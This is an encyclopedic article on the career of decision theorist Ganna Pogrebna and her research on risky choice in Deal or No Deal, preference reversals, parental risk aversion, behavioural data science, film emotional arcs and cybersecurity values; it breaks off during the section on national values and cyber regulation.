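# Ganna Pogrebna: career and work in decision theory, behavioural data science and AI

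## Who is Ganna Pogrebna, and what posts has she held?

Ganna Pogrebna (born 1980) is a British-Australian economist and decision theorist. She studies how people make decisions when the outcome is uncertain, and how to predict those decisions from data. Since September 2025 she has held the David Trimble Chair in Leadership and Organisational Transformation at Queen's University Belfast. Her early papers were about risky choices, including those of contestants on television game shows, and she later moved into cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI). She co-wrote a book on cyber risk for businesses, co-edited the *Cambridge Handbook of Behavioural Data Science*, and advises governments and international organisations on AI.

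She works in three fields. Decision theory is the study of how people choose, or should choose, when outcomes are uncertain. Experimental economics tests economic theories on people who make choices for real money, in a laboratory or a natural setting. Behavioural data science, the label she now uses for most of her work, combines behavioural science and data science to model and predict what people, algorithms and systems do.

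Besides the Belfast chair, she has a non-resident fellowship at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, which also began in September 2025. She still holds two older posts, as lead for behavioural data science at the Alan Turing Institute, the British national centre for data science and AI in London, and as a professor at the University of Sydney Business School. Both now appear to be honorary. Stackforce's *Ganna Pogrebna*, a recruitment profile that seems to be copied from her LinkedIn page, lists both as honorary, and The Conversation, a news site written by academics, already listed the Sydney post that way while she was still working at Charles Sturt University in Australia. On her website's *About Ganna* page, she uses both titles without "honorary".

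### Training and early posts

Pogrebna did not set out to be an economist. In an interview for a behavioural economics blog, she said she first enrolled in international relations because the course let her take a lot of mathematics and statistics alongside economics and law (van den Akker, 2019). At 18 she won a Freedom Support Act scholarship, funded by the US government for students from the former Soviet Union, to study economics in the United States. She holds a master's degree in economics from the University of Missouri, Kansas City, although in the interview she listed only two master's degrees, one in international economic relations and one in international law.

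After graduating, she was a trainee at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, in a directorate that dealt with biotechnology and law. Her website also lists jobs in retail and marketing, and in personal finance at American Express Financial Advisors in the US.

Pogrebna says a lecture in Prague changed her direction. Friends of hers were studying at Charles University, and she slipped into Andreas Ortmann's class on experimental economics, though she wasn't supposed to be there. Ortmann was running an auction with the students to demonstrate the "winner's curse". When nobody knows exactly what an item is worth, the highest bidder is usually the person who overestimated it most, and so pays too much. Pogrebna had never seen a decision experiment before, and she told van den Akker that she knew then that she had found what she wanted to do.

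She earned her doctorate in economics and social sciences at the University of Innsbruck in Austria. EconBiz's *Ganna Pogrebna*, a library record that draws on the German National Library, confirms where she earned it.

She then held several short research posts. The World Economic Forum's *Ganna Pogrebna*, a biography from her later years at Warwick, lists postdoctoral fellowships at Innsbruck, Bonn, the Humboldt University, Columbia University and the economics department at Warwick. At Columbia she belonged to the Institute for Social and Economic Research and Policy, according to EconBiz. The dates of these posts are poorly documented. Stackforce lists Columbia from January 2007 to January 2010, but as education, whereas the World Economic Forum and Charles Sturt University both describe it as employment. She was also a Leverhulme Research Fellow, then a research assistant professor and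 a research senior lecturer, in the economics department at Sheffield.

Her work was much the same from one post to the next. In AI Time Journal's *Interview with Ganna Pogrebna, Lead for Behavioral Data Science, Alan Turing Institute* (2020), she said she would write a mathematical model of how people decide, invite participants to a laboratory to make a series of decisions, and check the model against what they did. If the model failed, she wrote another. These studies usually involved several hundred people, and she wanted to know whether her theories would hold at a larger scale and outside the laboratory.

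### Posts from 2013

From 2013 the dates are much better, though the month-by-month version comes from Stackforce alone. Several of the posts overlap.

| Period | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2013 – Sep 2017 | Warwick Manufacturing Group | Associate Professor of Decision Science and Service Systems |
| Jul 2017 – present | Alan Turing Institute | Faculty Fellow |
| Sep 2017 – Jan 2019 | Warwick Manufacturing Group | Associate Fellow |
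| Sep 2017 – Jan 2020 | University of Birmingham | Professor of Behavioural Economics and Data Science |
| Jan 2019 – present | Alan Turing Institute | Lead for Behavioural Data Science (now honorary) |
| Feb 2019 – May 2024 | Alan Turing Institute | Turing University Lead for Birmingham |
| Jan 2020 – Jun 2021 | University of Birmingham | Professorial Research Fellow |
| Jan 2020 – present | University of Sydney | Professor of Business Analytics and Data Science (now honorary) |
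| Mar 2022 – Aug 2025 | Charles Sturt University | Executive Director, Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Futures Institute |
| Sep 2025 – present | Queen's University Belfast | David Trimble Chair |
| Sep 2025 – present | Australian Strategic Policy Institute | Non-resident fellow |

Her job at Warwick Manufacturing Group, the part of the University of Warwick that works with industry, gave her large datasets from real businesses, which she had not had in the laboratory. She worked with British companies on consumer choice, digital transformation and AI. Her first project used readings from sensors in people's homes to predict their choices as consumers. She told AI Time Journal that this project changed her life, and on her website she dates her work in behavioural data science from the same year. She also continued to work in decision theory at Warwick, where she helped set up a research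 group called Decision Research at Warwick, taught experimental economics to master's students, and in 2016 organised the Foundations of Risk and Utility conference, which she described to van den Akker as the flagship meeting of decision theorists.

Pogrebna held her first full chair at Birmingham. She taught game theory to third-year undergraduates from 2017 to 2019, in a module that won a Digital Innovation Prize in 2018, and set up a university-wide network for behavioural, experimental and data science. The Turing Institute appointed her a fellow the year she moved to Birmingham. As its lead for behavioural data science from 2019, she tried to get other researchers to recognise the field, partly through a special interest group at the institute. She also worked on models that combine decision theory with machine learning, an approach she calls anthropomorphic learning. She was also the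 institute's representative for Birmingham. Her Stackforce profile lists that role until May 2024, almost three years after she left the university, which may be a mistake or may just mean that nobody updated the entry.

She started the Sydney post in January 2020 and for eighteen months held it alongside a research fellowship at Birmingham. She belonged to the business school's Discipline of Business Analytics, which she listed as her affiliation in a conference paper, Pogrebna (2021), *Anthropomorphic learning*. In 2021 she taught three units there, on business transformation with analytics and AI, visual data analytics, and advanced business analytics.

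### The institute at Charles Sturt University

Charles Sturt University, which has campuses in regional Australia, hired Pogrebna to start and run a research institute. The university announced the appointment in *Cybersecurity and AI a new way forward for regional research and futures* (2022). The institute was then called the Cybersecurity and Data Science Institute, and Pogrebna was its "Inaugural Academic Director", though the announcement also uses the title she kept, executive director.

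She argued that the institute was needed because most AI research happens in large cities, so people understand little about what AI could do for the regions. She had spent several weeks visiting the campuses before the announcement, and said she wanted to avoid "building a silo". The institute would support the university's existing researchers, find them collaborators in Australia and abroad, and take on practical projects with industry. It would also consult First Nations advisers and try to bring more women and people from minority groups into cybersecurity and data science. She planned to partner with two other Charles Sturt institutes, one for agriculture, water and the environment and one for rural health, on digital systems for farming and medicine. This work would include methods to verify that such systems are sound, accountable and resilient.

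By July 2024 the university was calling it the Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Futures Institute (AICF). It has since become a "Centre" on the university's own pages, where Charles Sturt University lists three research programmes:

- agricultural technology and environmental data science, with an emphasis on keeping farm technology secure against cyberattack;
- AI and digital health, which the centre runs together with the Rural Health Research Institute;
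- supply chains, regional and global, and how to make them withstand shocks such as a pandemic.

That list dates from after she left, so it does not prove which programmes she ran. But the first two match the 2022 plan closely enough that they probably go back to her time.

A good part of her own research in these years was on cybersecurity. Her page on dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists her as co-author of a 2022 paper on detecting spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim), a 2024 classification of insider threats to organisations, and two papers with Arash Mahboubi and colleagues on threat hunting, the search for intruders whom a network's automatic defences have missed. It also lists medical papers on diagnosing sleep apnoea and finding brain tumours in scans. It is hard to tell how much of this was institute work, since most of these papers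 have many authors and dblp does not record their employers.

According to Pogrebna's website, the institute won Research Institution of the Year in Cybersecurity in Australia in 2025, as well as Innovator of the Year and an Emerging Leadership Award at that year's Women in AI Asia-Pacific Awards. She left the institute in August 2025.

Her Belfast chair is in leadership. In her most recent description of herself, the Churchill Fellowship's *Ganna Pogrebna*, she says she works on how people and organisations make decisions with AI and other automated systems in public services, business, healthcare and security.

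### Publications, funding and editorial work

The large totals in Pogrebna's biographies need some care. Her profile at the European Leadership Network, a think tank on European security, is titled *Ganna Pogrebna* and lists over 150 peer-reviewed articles, three books, and leadership of research programmes with total funding of more than AUD 30 million. The clients and funders it lists include the World Bank, the UK Ministry of Defence, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and Australia's Office of National Intelligence.

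No index comes near 150. Her Rankless profile, which uses data from the open bibliographic database OpenAlex, showed 57 papers and 701 citations in 2025. dblp had 25 records in December 2025, but it covers only computer science, and the 25 include a published correction and several preprints of papers also listed in their journal versions. The two counts overlap, so they can't be added together. Rankless warns that its records are incomplete and that databases sometimes fail to match papers to the right author. The gap could come from poor coverage in the indexes, a broader definition of what counts in the figure of 150, or both, and only a full publication list would settle it.

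In September 2019 Pogrebna told van den Akker that she had won almost £14 million in grants over five years. When Charles Sturt University hired her in 2022, it put the total at over A$26 million since 2013. At 2019 exchange rates £14 million was roughly A$25 million, so the two figures may well cover mostly the same grants. The university also wrote that she "led, as well as contributed to" the projects behind them, so the sums are not hers alone. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, paid for many of the projects through its councils for social science and for engineering.

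She is methods editor of *The Leadership Quarterly*, an associate editor of *Judgment and Decision Making* and an editor at *Scientific Reports*.

### Honours

Her earliest honour is the Leverhulme Research Fellowship, which she held at Sheffield. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, awarded it in recognition of her work on analysing and modelling risk.

In 2018 the British Academy of Management gave a team led by Pogrebna an award in organisational psychology. The University of Birmingham's *Birmingham researcher receives British Academy of Management Award* describes the winning paper, which proposed a questionnaire for measuring, along five dimensions, how people perceive cyber risks and how readily they take them. The team tested it on representative samples from the US and one other country.

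In January 2020, Pogrebna won TechWomen100, a British prize for women in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. AI Time Journal also named her on its 2020 list of inspiring data scientists.

Her Australian awards are for cybersecurity. Women in AI, which works to close the gender gap in the field, shortlisted her in 2022 and gave her its Asia-Pacific award for AI in risk and cybersecurity in 2024. In Charles Sturt University's *International AI award for risk and cybersecurity* (2024), she said that her path into cybersecurity "grew out of my work in decision theory". The university and her institute sponsored a different category of the same awards, for agribusiness and rural development. She was also a finalist in the 2024 Australian AI Awards, and her website gives the category as Female Leader of the Year. The Australian Women in Security Awards named her their AI in Cyber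 Security Champion in 2025. Cyber Daily's *2025 Winners & Finalists* (2025), for the Australian Cyber Awards, lists her under female cyber security leader of the year in the enterprise class.

Most recently, Pogrebna received a Churchill Fellowship for 2026, which will pay for research abroad. She plans to study how leaders in Japan, Singapore and the United States manage teams in which people work alongside AI systems and robots, in both cities and rural areas. She then plans to use her findings to write practical guidance for British institutions.

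## What did her research on risky choice find?

Pogrebna's early papers tested theories of how people choose between gambles. The standard one in economics is expected utility theory. It assumes that a person assigns a number, the utility, to every possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Extra money usually adds less utility the more someone already has, so most people are what economists call risk averse and would take a sure €50,000 over an even chance of €100,000 or nothing.

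Its main rival is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they own now, and give small probabilities too much weight. They are also loss averse, which means a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. Loss aversion is the usual explanation for the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, students who had received a $6 mug wanted a median price of $7 to sell it, while students without a mug would pay $3.50.

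Most laboratory tests with real payments involve small sums, about the price of a mug. Pogrebna and Pavlo Blavatskyy, an economist then at the University of Zurich, used the television show *Deal or No Deal* to study what people do when the stakes are large. The top prize was €500,000 in France and Italy and £250,000 in Britain.

### Swapping boxes

A contestant on the show has a sealed box with an unknown prize in it. She opens the other boxes one by one, and each reveals a prize that is not in hers. Every few boxes, the "bank" either offers her money for her box or lets her swap it for any other sealed box. The game takes no skill, and everyone can see which prizes remain.

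The swap is a neat test of loss aversion. Suppose two boxes remain, one holding €10 and the other €50,000. A contestant has an even chance of each prize whether she keeps her box or swaps it. Her expected utility is 0.5 × u(€10) + 0.5 × u(€50,000) either way, so under expected utility theory she has no reason to prefer either box, however much she dislikes risk.

Prospect theory gives a different answer if she treats the contents of her own box as already hers. Keeping the box then scores zero, because nothing changes. Swapping gains her €49,990 half the time and costs her €49,990 the other half. If the value of money is linear and losses count double, swapping scores

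0.5 × 49,990 − 0.5 × 2 × 49,990 = −24,995

and she refuses. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2010), in *Endowment effects?*, showed that the same result holds with more boxes, and for contestants who think ahead to later offers, under fairly standard assumptions about how people weight probabilities. A contestant like this should never swap.

Real contestants swapped quite often:

| Version | Episodes | Contestants with a swap offer | Accepted the first offer | Accepted at least one offer |
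|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 49 | 41 | 46% | 73% |
| Italian | 100 | 100 | 40% | 47% |
| British | 355 | 63 | 43% | 43% |

French contestants often had several chances to swap, which can inflate their figure of 73%. Someone who tosses a coin at each of two offers will accept at least one of them 75% of the time. First offers are the fairer comparison, and on those the three countries look much alike.

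These rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone is loss averse about the contents of their box, but they don't show that contestants were completely indifferent either. Across the three countries, 86 of 204 contestants (42%) accepted their first offer. If they had all decided by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. Contestants seem slightly inclined to keep their own box, which is why Blavatskyy and Pogrebna call the endowment effect weak rather than absent.

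A bigger problem is the reference point, because the contestant doesn't know what is in her box. If she thinks of what she owns as a chance at the remaining prizes, a swap gives her exactly the same chance, and even a very loss-averse person would have no reason to fear it. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna argue that Italian contestants did feel they owned the contents of their boxes. They cite as evidence that 90% of those who swapped did not open their old box straight away, and that those who accepted the first offer opened 5.6 others before it on average. This evidence is weak because fourteen boxes were usually still sealed at the first offer, so a contestant who opened boxes in random order would skip the old one on her first pick 92% of the time and open six others before it on average.

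The study also can't show that the high stakes weakened the endowment effect, because it had no low-stakes version of the show for comparison. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, found the reverse in the laboratory, where higher stakes made people more likely to act as if they were loss averse.

The claim became more modest between drafts, and the later version fits the data better. The first version, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2006), covered only the Italian show and was titled *Loss Aversion? Not with Half-a-Million on the Table!* Its abstract reported that 46% of contestants violated the assumption of loss aversion. In the journal version, the title was a question about endowment effects, with "even" in place of "not".

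### Long shots

Prospect theory also predicts that people will be keener on long shots than on likely wins, because they give small probabilities too much weight. Laboratory experiments support this. In one by Tversky and Kahneman, people valued a gamble above its average payout in 78% of cases when the chance of winning was under 10%, but in only 10% of cases when it was over 50%. However, the evidence for large prizes came from hypothetical questions.

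Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2008), in *Risk Aversion When Gains Are Likely and Unlikely*, looked for the same pattern in 114 Italian and 256 British episodes. They estimated that an equivalent laboratory experiment would have cost about €9 million. They picked out two groups of contestants who had five boxes left in the game. In one group, a single box held a large prize, so the contestant had a 20% chance of owning it. In the other, four boxes held large prizes, so the contestant had an 80% chance of owning one of them. "Large" meant more than €500 in Italy or £750 in Britain, the amounts at which the on-screen list of prizes splits into two columns.

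The comparison works only if the bank treats both groups alike, so the researchers checked how it sets its offers. Offers depended mostly on the average of the remaining prizes and the number of boxes left. After controlling for these, the researchers found no detectable effect of the probability of a large prize. So if people are less risk averse when a large prize is unlikely, contestants in the 20% group should have rejected the bank's offers more often.

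The 20% group rejected the offer slightly more often than the 80% group. In Italy the rates were 69.2% (9 of 13 people) and 65.0% (13 of 20), and in Britain they were 69.6% (16 of 23) and 60.0% (15 of 25). Neither difference was statistically significant, even when Blavatskyy and Pogrebna varied the threshold for a large prize from €5 to €30,000. They concluded that attitudes to risk were the same in both groups, and counted this as indirect support for expected utility theory when stakes are high.

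A sample of 81 people is too small to support that conclusion. Both gaps are in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Pooling the two countries gives a gap of 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21 points. This is precise enough to rule out a very strong taste for long shots, but a moderate one remains possible.

### The case for prospect theory

Other economists studied the same show and reached conclusions closer to prospect theory. Thierry Post, Martijn van den Assem, Guido Baltussen and Richard Thaler analysed 151 contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, in work that became the first chapter of van den Assem's 2008 thesis, *Deal or No Deal?* They found that contestants' choices depended on how the game had gone. People who had just lost the biggest prizes took more risks, and many of them rejected offers above the average of what remained.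 Big winners also took more risks.

Standard expected utility theory cannot explain this, because it implies that two people facing the same prizes should choose the same way however they got there. Prospect theory can explain it if the reference point adjusts slowly. The average prize in the Dutch show was about €400,000, so a contestant who can now expect only a few tens of thousands may still feel that she is losing and gamble to get back to where she was. In a later chapter covering ten versions of the show and more than 1,100 contestants, van den Assem reports that people responded mainly to how large the stakes were relative to the start of the game, and much less to the absolute amounts.

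These findings conflict with Pogrebna's less than they appear to. Prospect theory makes several claims, and Post and colleagues' best evidence is for the one about reference points. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna tested loss aversion in one unusual kind of trade, and then the overweighting of small probabilities. Someone could measure her winnings against what she had hoped for and still not care which of two identical boxes she holds. Post and colleagues also did not choose between the theories, noting that expected utility theory might fit as well if it used an unusual utility function that changed with earlier outcomes.

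They left out the French and Italian shows because the banker there knows what is in the boxes, so an offer could be a hint. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna have a good reply for the Italian show. Its rules require the first offer in every episode to be a swap, so that offer gives the contestant no information, and second swap offers were about equally common whether her box held a good prize or a bad one. The French swaps are more open to the objection, since no rule required the banker to offer them.

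More recent research has made it less surprising that many contestants swapped. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) ran three surveys with real payments on representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all. They found that about half were loss *tolerant*, meaning that they accept gambles that lose money on average. In one survey, 60% took an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Chapman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 150 studies in which losses counted 1.96 times as much as gains on average, but much of the older evidence comes from students, and game-show contestants are closer to the general public. The stakes in the three surveys were tiny, however, and Chapman and colleagues still think prospect theory is right that people treat gains and losses differently.

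### Choices that change from one day to the next

All of these tests have to deal with people's inconsistency. In a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, participants could accept or refuse gambles with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize, which varied between gambles. They faced each gamble up to 14 times over several weeks. One participant always refused when the prize was 7 cents or less and always accepted when it was 16 cents, but in between he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused. Economists call this probabilistic choice, and a theory of it has to predict how often someone will pick an option.

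Researchers can add randomness to a theory of choice in several ways. In a "tremble" model, people know what they want but occasionally pick at random. In a Fechner model, they misjudge how much better one option is than the other, so they make the most mistakes when the options are close in value. In a random utility model, their tastes vary from moment to moment.

Researchers often choose a model of random choice without much thought, and Pogrebna's work with Blavatskyy suggests that this is a mistake. In *Models of stochastic choice and decision theories*, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2010) combined seven popular decision theories with five models of random choice, using the Italian and British game-show data. In the working paper of the same title, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2007) reported that the ranking of the theories changed with the model of randomness. This matters for the argument over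 prospect theory, because a theory can rank higher due to an assumption about errors that has nothing to do with gains, losses or utility. Van den Assem similarly advises checking whether results hold under different assumptions about errors.

Pogrebna's other main collaborator on this subject was Graham Loomes, an economist at Warwick. They studied an old puzzle called preference reversal. Given a choice between an 80% chance of £12 and a 20% chance of £50, many people pick the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when they value each separately. Few people do the opposite.

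One explanation is that preferences are circular. A person might prefer the risky bet to £9, £9 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the risky one. Another is that pricing and choosing are different mental tasks, and that being asked for a price draws attention to the big prize. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) ran two experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

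They worked out a bet's value to each participant from repeated choices between the bet and various sure amounts, without asking anyone to name a value. A participant might take the bet 77% of the time against one sure amount, and less often as that amount rose. The bet's value was the sure amount at which the participant would choose each option half the time.

When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values in this way, most of the reversals disappeared, and those that remained were small. When they asked the same people to state a value directly, the usual reversals came back strongly. So the reversals come mainly from asking for a price, and most people's preferences are not circular, even though their choices are noisy. Governments sometimes use surveys of what people would pay for, say, a cleaner river to decide which projects to fund. If those stated prices are distorted in the same way,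 a government could fund projects that its citizens would not choose.

An earlier experiment raised a related doubt about measures of risk aversion. In a 2014 paper, *Measuring Individual Risk Attitudes when Preferences are Imprecise*, Loomes and Pogrebna compared three standard methods. Participants made a list of choices between gambles, ranked a set of gambles, and divided a budget between payoffs that depended on chance. Most did not show the same attitude to risk across the three. In a summary for other economists, *Risk attitudes are context specific*, Loomes and Pogrebna advised researchers to pick a method that resembles the decision they care about, and ideally to use at least two.

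### Daughters and risk aversion

With the economist Andrew Oswald and the evolutionary biologist David Haig, Pogrebna tested whether learning the sex of a baby changes how parents feel about risk. For *Female babies and risk-aversion* (2018), they surveyed 340 mothers at a maternity hospital in southern Ukraine, then repeated the study with 111 mothers and 75 male partners in Sheffield. They also followed a separate group of 95 British parents from early pregnancy until after the birth.

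Pogrebna and her colleagues measured risk aversion with the Holt-Laury test, a list of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. The point at which someone switches from one type of gamble to the other gives a score from 0 (seeks risk) to 10 (avoids it). Among the 526 parents surveyed once, those with a daughter, born or unborn, scored about 3 points higher than those with a son.

| Parents who knew the baby's sex | Son | Daughter |
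|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian mothers | 3.27 | 7.40 |
| British mothers | 4.64 | 6.59 |
| British fathers | 3.80 | 6.32 |

The timing of the change is the best evidence that the news itself caused it. Parents usually learn the sex at a scan around week 20. Before then, British mothers carrying sons and those carrying daughters had almost identical scores, 4.39 and 4.48. In the group of 95, the average score rose from 4.10 to 5.65 among parents who learned they were having a girl and fell from 3.83 to 3.33 among those expecting a boy. After the birth, the gap was only a little narrower. Hormones are an unlikely explanation, because fathers changed too. Parents of daughters also reported wearing seatbelts more and feeling less secure about money.

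The effect was smaller in the group of 95 than in the larger survey. The rise and the fall together come to about 2 points, which is probably the better estimate because it compares each person with their earlier self. Pogrebna and colleagues describe parents of daughters as nearly twice as risk averse as parents of sons, but "twice" doesn't mean much on a scale that records where someone switches in a list. The list is also just one of the three methods that Pogrebna and Loomes had found to give conflicting results, although the seatbelt answers give the finding a little more support.

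Only 37% of the people Pogrebna and her colleagues approached in Ukraine took part, and 34% in Britain. Most of the Ukrainian mothers made their choices without real money at stake, although paid and unpaid participants gave similar answers. The researchers do not know why the effect occurs. They suggest that parents may have absorbed an old idea that girls need more protection, but did not test this.

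The size of the effect is a reason for caution. The baby's sex accounted for over a third of the variation in scores in the larger survey, while researchers in the field have struggled to explain much of the variation at all. Pogrebna and colleagues could not tell how long the change lasts. They point to a 2017 study by Soo Hong Chew and others, which found that Chinese parents of twins were less risk averse if they had sons. Those children were older, and Chew and colleagues did not follow the parents through pregnancy, so their study cannot confirm the jump after the scan.

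## How does she combine behavioural science with data science?

Pogrebna, who dates her move into behavioural data science to 2013, thinks that decision theory and data science each lack something the other has.

In a laboratory, a researcher can change one thing at a time and see how people's choices respond, but a few hundred volunteers choosing between gambles are very different from millions of people shopping. Machine learning uses programs to find patterns in large amounts of data. It may accurately predict which brand someone will buy without revealing why, as Pogrebna wrote in *What Is Behavioral Data Science and How to Get into It?*, an essay in Habit Weekly. She also thinks its predictions are often poor because the algorithms ignore what behavioural scientists already know. Her usual example is product recommendations on sites like Amazon, which she says very few people find helpful,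 though she cites no data on this.

In her essay, Pogrebna also discusses the empty shelves of the COVID-19 pandemic. Retailers usually forecast demand for each product from its past sales, which works while demand is steady. Panic buying disrupted demand, and planners who corrected the forecasts by hand often made things worse. She hopes models of how people behave in such conditions will help shops cope with the next shock.

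She also wants to predict demand for products that don't exist yet. She told AI Time Journal that behavioural data scientists can predict which features a particular customer will want tomorrow, so that a company can make a product to match. Traditional marketers start with a product and look for people who might buy it.

She defines the field to include algorithms and systems as well as consumers. She includes algorithms because they have their own regular patterns and biases, and by systems she means things such as markets and social networks.

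### Anthropomorphic learning

At the Turing Institute, Pogrebna works on anthropomorphic learning, a method that combines behavioural science with data science. A behavioural model of choice usually has a few quantities with a clear meaning, such as a person's degree of loss aversion. A machine learning algorithm can also pick up patterns that nobody thought to put in the model.

One simple way to build a hybrid like this is to calculate what the theory predicts for each choice and give that prediction to the algorithm along with the raw data. Suppose an insurer wants to know who will pay for extra cover. Prospect theory gives a first estimate based on the size and probability of the possible loss. The algorithm might learn that people who have recently made a claim buy more cover than the theory predicts. Because the algorithm starts from a reasonable guess, it should need fewer examples.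 The insurer can also see how much of the prediction comes from the theory.

In her 2021 conference abstract, Pogrebna claimed that anthropomorphic learning is explainable, needs less training data and generally predicts better than existing algorithms. In her essay, she makes the narrower claim that it often predicts better in retail. Charles Sturt University's *Connect and collaborate*, a page seeking partners for the research, says that it often outperforms deep learning, which is machine learning that uses large neural networks. None of the three gives figures or specifies which theories and algorithms she combined, so these claims are hard to assess. The algorithms she compared it with in 2021 have also improved a great deal since.

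The best evidence for combining behavioural theory with machine learning comes from other researchers. Reichman, Griffiths and colleagues tested a hybrid called BEAST-GB in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*. It joins a behavioural theory to an algorithm that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. BEAST-GB won a competition to predict risky choices. On two large datasets, it was more accurate than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted well in experiments unlike those it had learned from. These results support hybrids, but BEAST-GB is not Pogrebna's model, and choices between gambles are what decision theorists understand best, so hybrids may have less of an advantage in predicting what people buy when they shop.

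Two of Pogrebna's best-known studies with large datasets, one about films and the other about cybersecurity, use simpler methods instead of a hybrid model.

### The shape of a hit film

The novelist Kurt Vonnegut suggested that a story can be drawn as a line that rises and falls with its characters' fortunes. Researchers at the University of Vermont later sorted 1,327 novels into six such shapes, or "emotional arcs". Pogrebna, Marco Del Vecchio, Alexander Kharlamov and Glenn Parry wanted to know whether films have the same arcs, and which arcs make the most money.

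Del Vecchio, Kharlamov and colleagues (2018), in *The Data Science of Hollywood*, started with 156,568 subtitle files from a website where volunteers post them. They removed duplicates, short files, files from unranked contributors and films with no revenue figures, which left 6,174 films. They then took four steps:

1. They scored every word with a dictionary of emotional terms, as 1 if it was positive, −1 if negative and 0 if neutral, and used these to score each sentence.
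2. They smoothed the scores into a curve and sampled it at 100 evenly spaced points, so that they could compare films of different lengths.
3. They used a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, to group films with similar curves.
4. They compared the groups' domestic revenue, which for most of the films means revenue in the United States.

K-means sorts data into however many groups the researcher specifies. Del Vecchio and colleagues tried 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and chose six because fewer groups fitted the curves poorly and more produced near-duplicates. The choice is sensible, but it's weak evidence that films naturally come in six kinds.

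| Arc | Shape | Films | Mean revenue ($m) | Median revenue ($m) | Mean IMDb user rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rags to riches | Rise | 632 | 29.7 | 8.6 | 6.64 |
| Riches to rags | Fall | 1,402 | 29.9 | 7.8 | 6.52 |
| Man in a hole | Fall, rise | 1,598 | 37.5 | 13.5 | 6.45 |
| Icarus | Rise, fall | 1,113 | 30.6 | 7.9 | 6.54 |
| Cinderella | Rise, fall, rise | 804 | 33.6 | 10.8 | 6.51 |
| Oedipus | Fall, rise, fall | 625 | 31.4 | 9.1 | 6.52 |

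"Man in a hole" films, in which things go wrong and then get better, earned $6.6 million more on average than the others, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers had expected Icarus and Oedipus films to do well too, because novels with those arcs get the most downloads, but neither type earned significantly more than the rest.

Viewers rated man-in-a-hole films slightly lower than other films on the film website IMDb, but left more ratings and reviews. Del Vecchio and colleagues concluded that these films succeed because people talk about them, even if they don't like them more. But a film that sells more tickets will also collect more reviews, so the talk could just as easily result from the revenue.

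The arc also does little to predict how much any one film will earn. Revenue varies so much that whether a film is a man-in-a-hole story explains only about 0.2% of the variation.

Much of the $6.6 million may also come from bigger budgets. Budget estimates were available for 3,051 of the films, and among these the man-in-a-hole advantage was $5.2 million, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The man-in-a-hole films also cost about $3.7 million more to make than the others. Since each extra $1 million of budget was associated with roughly $1 million more in domestic revenue, the budget difference could account for most of the $5.2 million.

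Del Vecchio and colleagues rejected this explanation, pointing out that films with three other arcs had budgets that were not significantly lower, yet earned no more than the rest. They did not report a regression that included both budget and arc, which would have been the direct test. Their closest test compared films within eight budget bands. Man-in-a-hole films earned more than the others in four bands and less in the other four, and none of the differences was significant. Averaged across the bands, the advantage shrinks to about $1 million.

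The data omit other influences, such as stars and marketing. The scores also come only from words, so a tense scene with no dialogue does not register. A studio that rewrote a script to fit the arc would have little reason to expect an extra $6 million. The researchers warned studios against simply picking man-in-a-hole scripts, because any of the six arcs can make money with the right genre and budget.

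### Cybersecurity as a behavioural problem

In 2019 Pogrebna and Mark Skilton published *Navigating New Cyber Risks*, a book for businesses. She told van den Akker that she and Skilton argue in it that cybersecurity is a behavioural science rather than a technical field. They start with the history of cyber threats and what motivates cybercriminals, then explain how a business can plan for attacks, build defences and manage threats.

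Their focus on people makes sense, because a company can encrypt all its files and still lose them if an employee types a password into a fake login page. But the claim that security depends on behaviour as much as on technology is easier to defend than the stronger one Pogrebna gave van den Akker. Some security work is plainly technical, including parts of her own later research on finding intruders in networks.

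People also differ in how they think about cyber risk. A 2018 *Forbes* article summarising the research listed three attitudes in its headline: relaxed, anxious and ignorant. These differences matter to anyone who writes security training, because people who don't know about a threat need information, while people who know and don't care probably need something else. The prize-winning questionnaire from Pogrebna's team could help a company tell these two groups apart.

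### National values and cyber regulation

Kharlamov and Pogrebna then applied similar ideas to whole countries. In *Using human values-based approach to understand cross-cultural commitment toward regulation and governance* (2019), they asked whether national values explain why some governments do more about cybersecurity than others.

Their data on values came from a survey designed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. More than 75,000 people in 74 countries, many of them schoolteachers or college students, rated how important values such as obedience, creativity and pleasure were as guiding principles in their lives. Kharlamov and Pogrebna focused on two of the scores. "Embeddedness" is high in countries where people stress tradition, obedience and social order. "Autonomy" has an affective part, about enjoyment and excitement, and an intellectual part, about freedom and curiosity.

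To measure governments' commitment, they used the 2017 Global Cybersecurity Index from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. It combines 25 indicators on a country's laws, technical bodies, national strategy, training and cooperation.

They expected people in countries with high autonomy to take more risks online, so that governments would regulate more to compensate. In countries with high embeddedness, people would be more cautious and governments could rely on social norms. The correlations went the way they predicted:

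| Value score | Cybersecurity index | Government effectiveness | Rule of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | −0.41 | −0.73 | −0.71 |
| Affective autonomy | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
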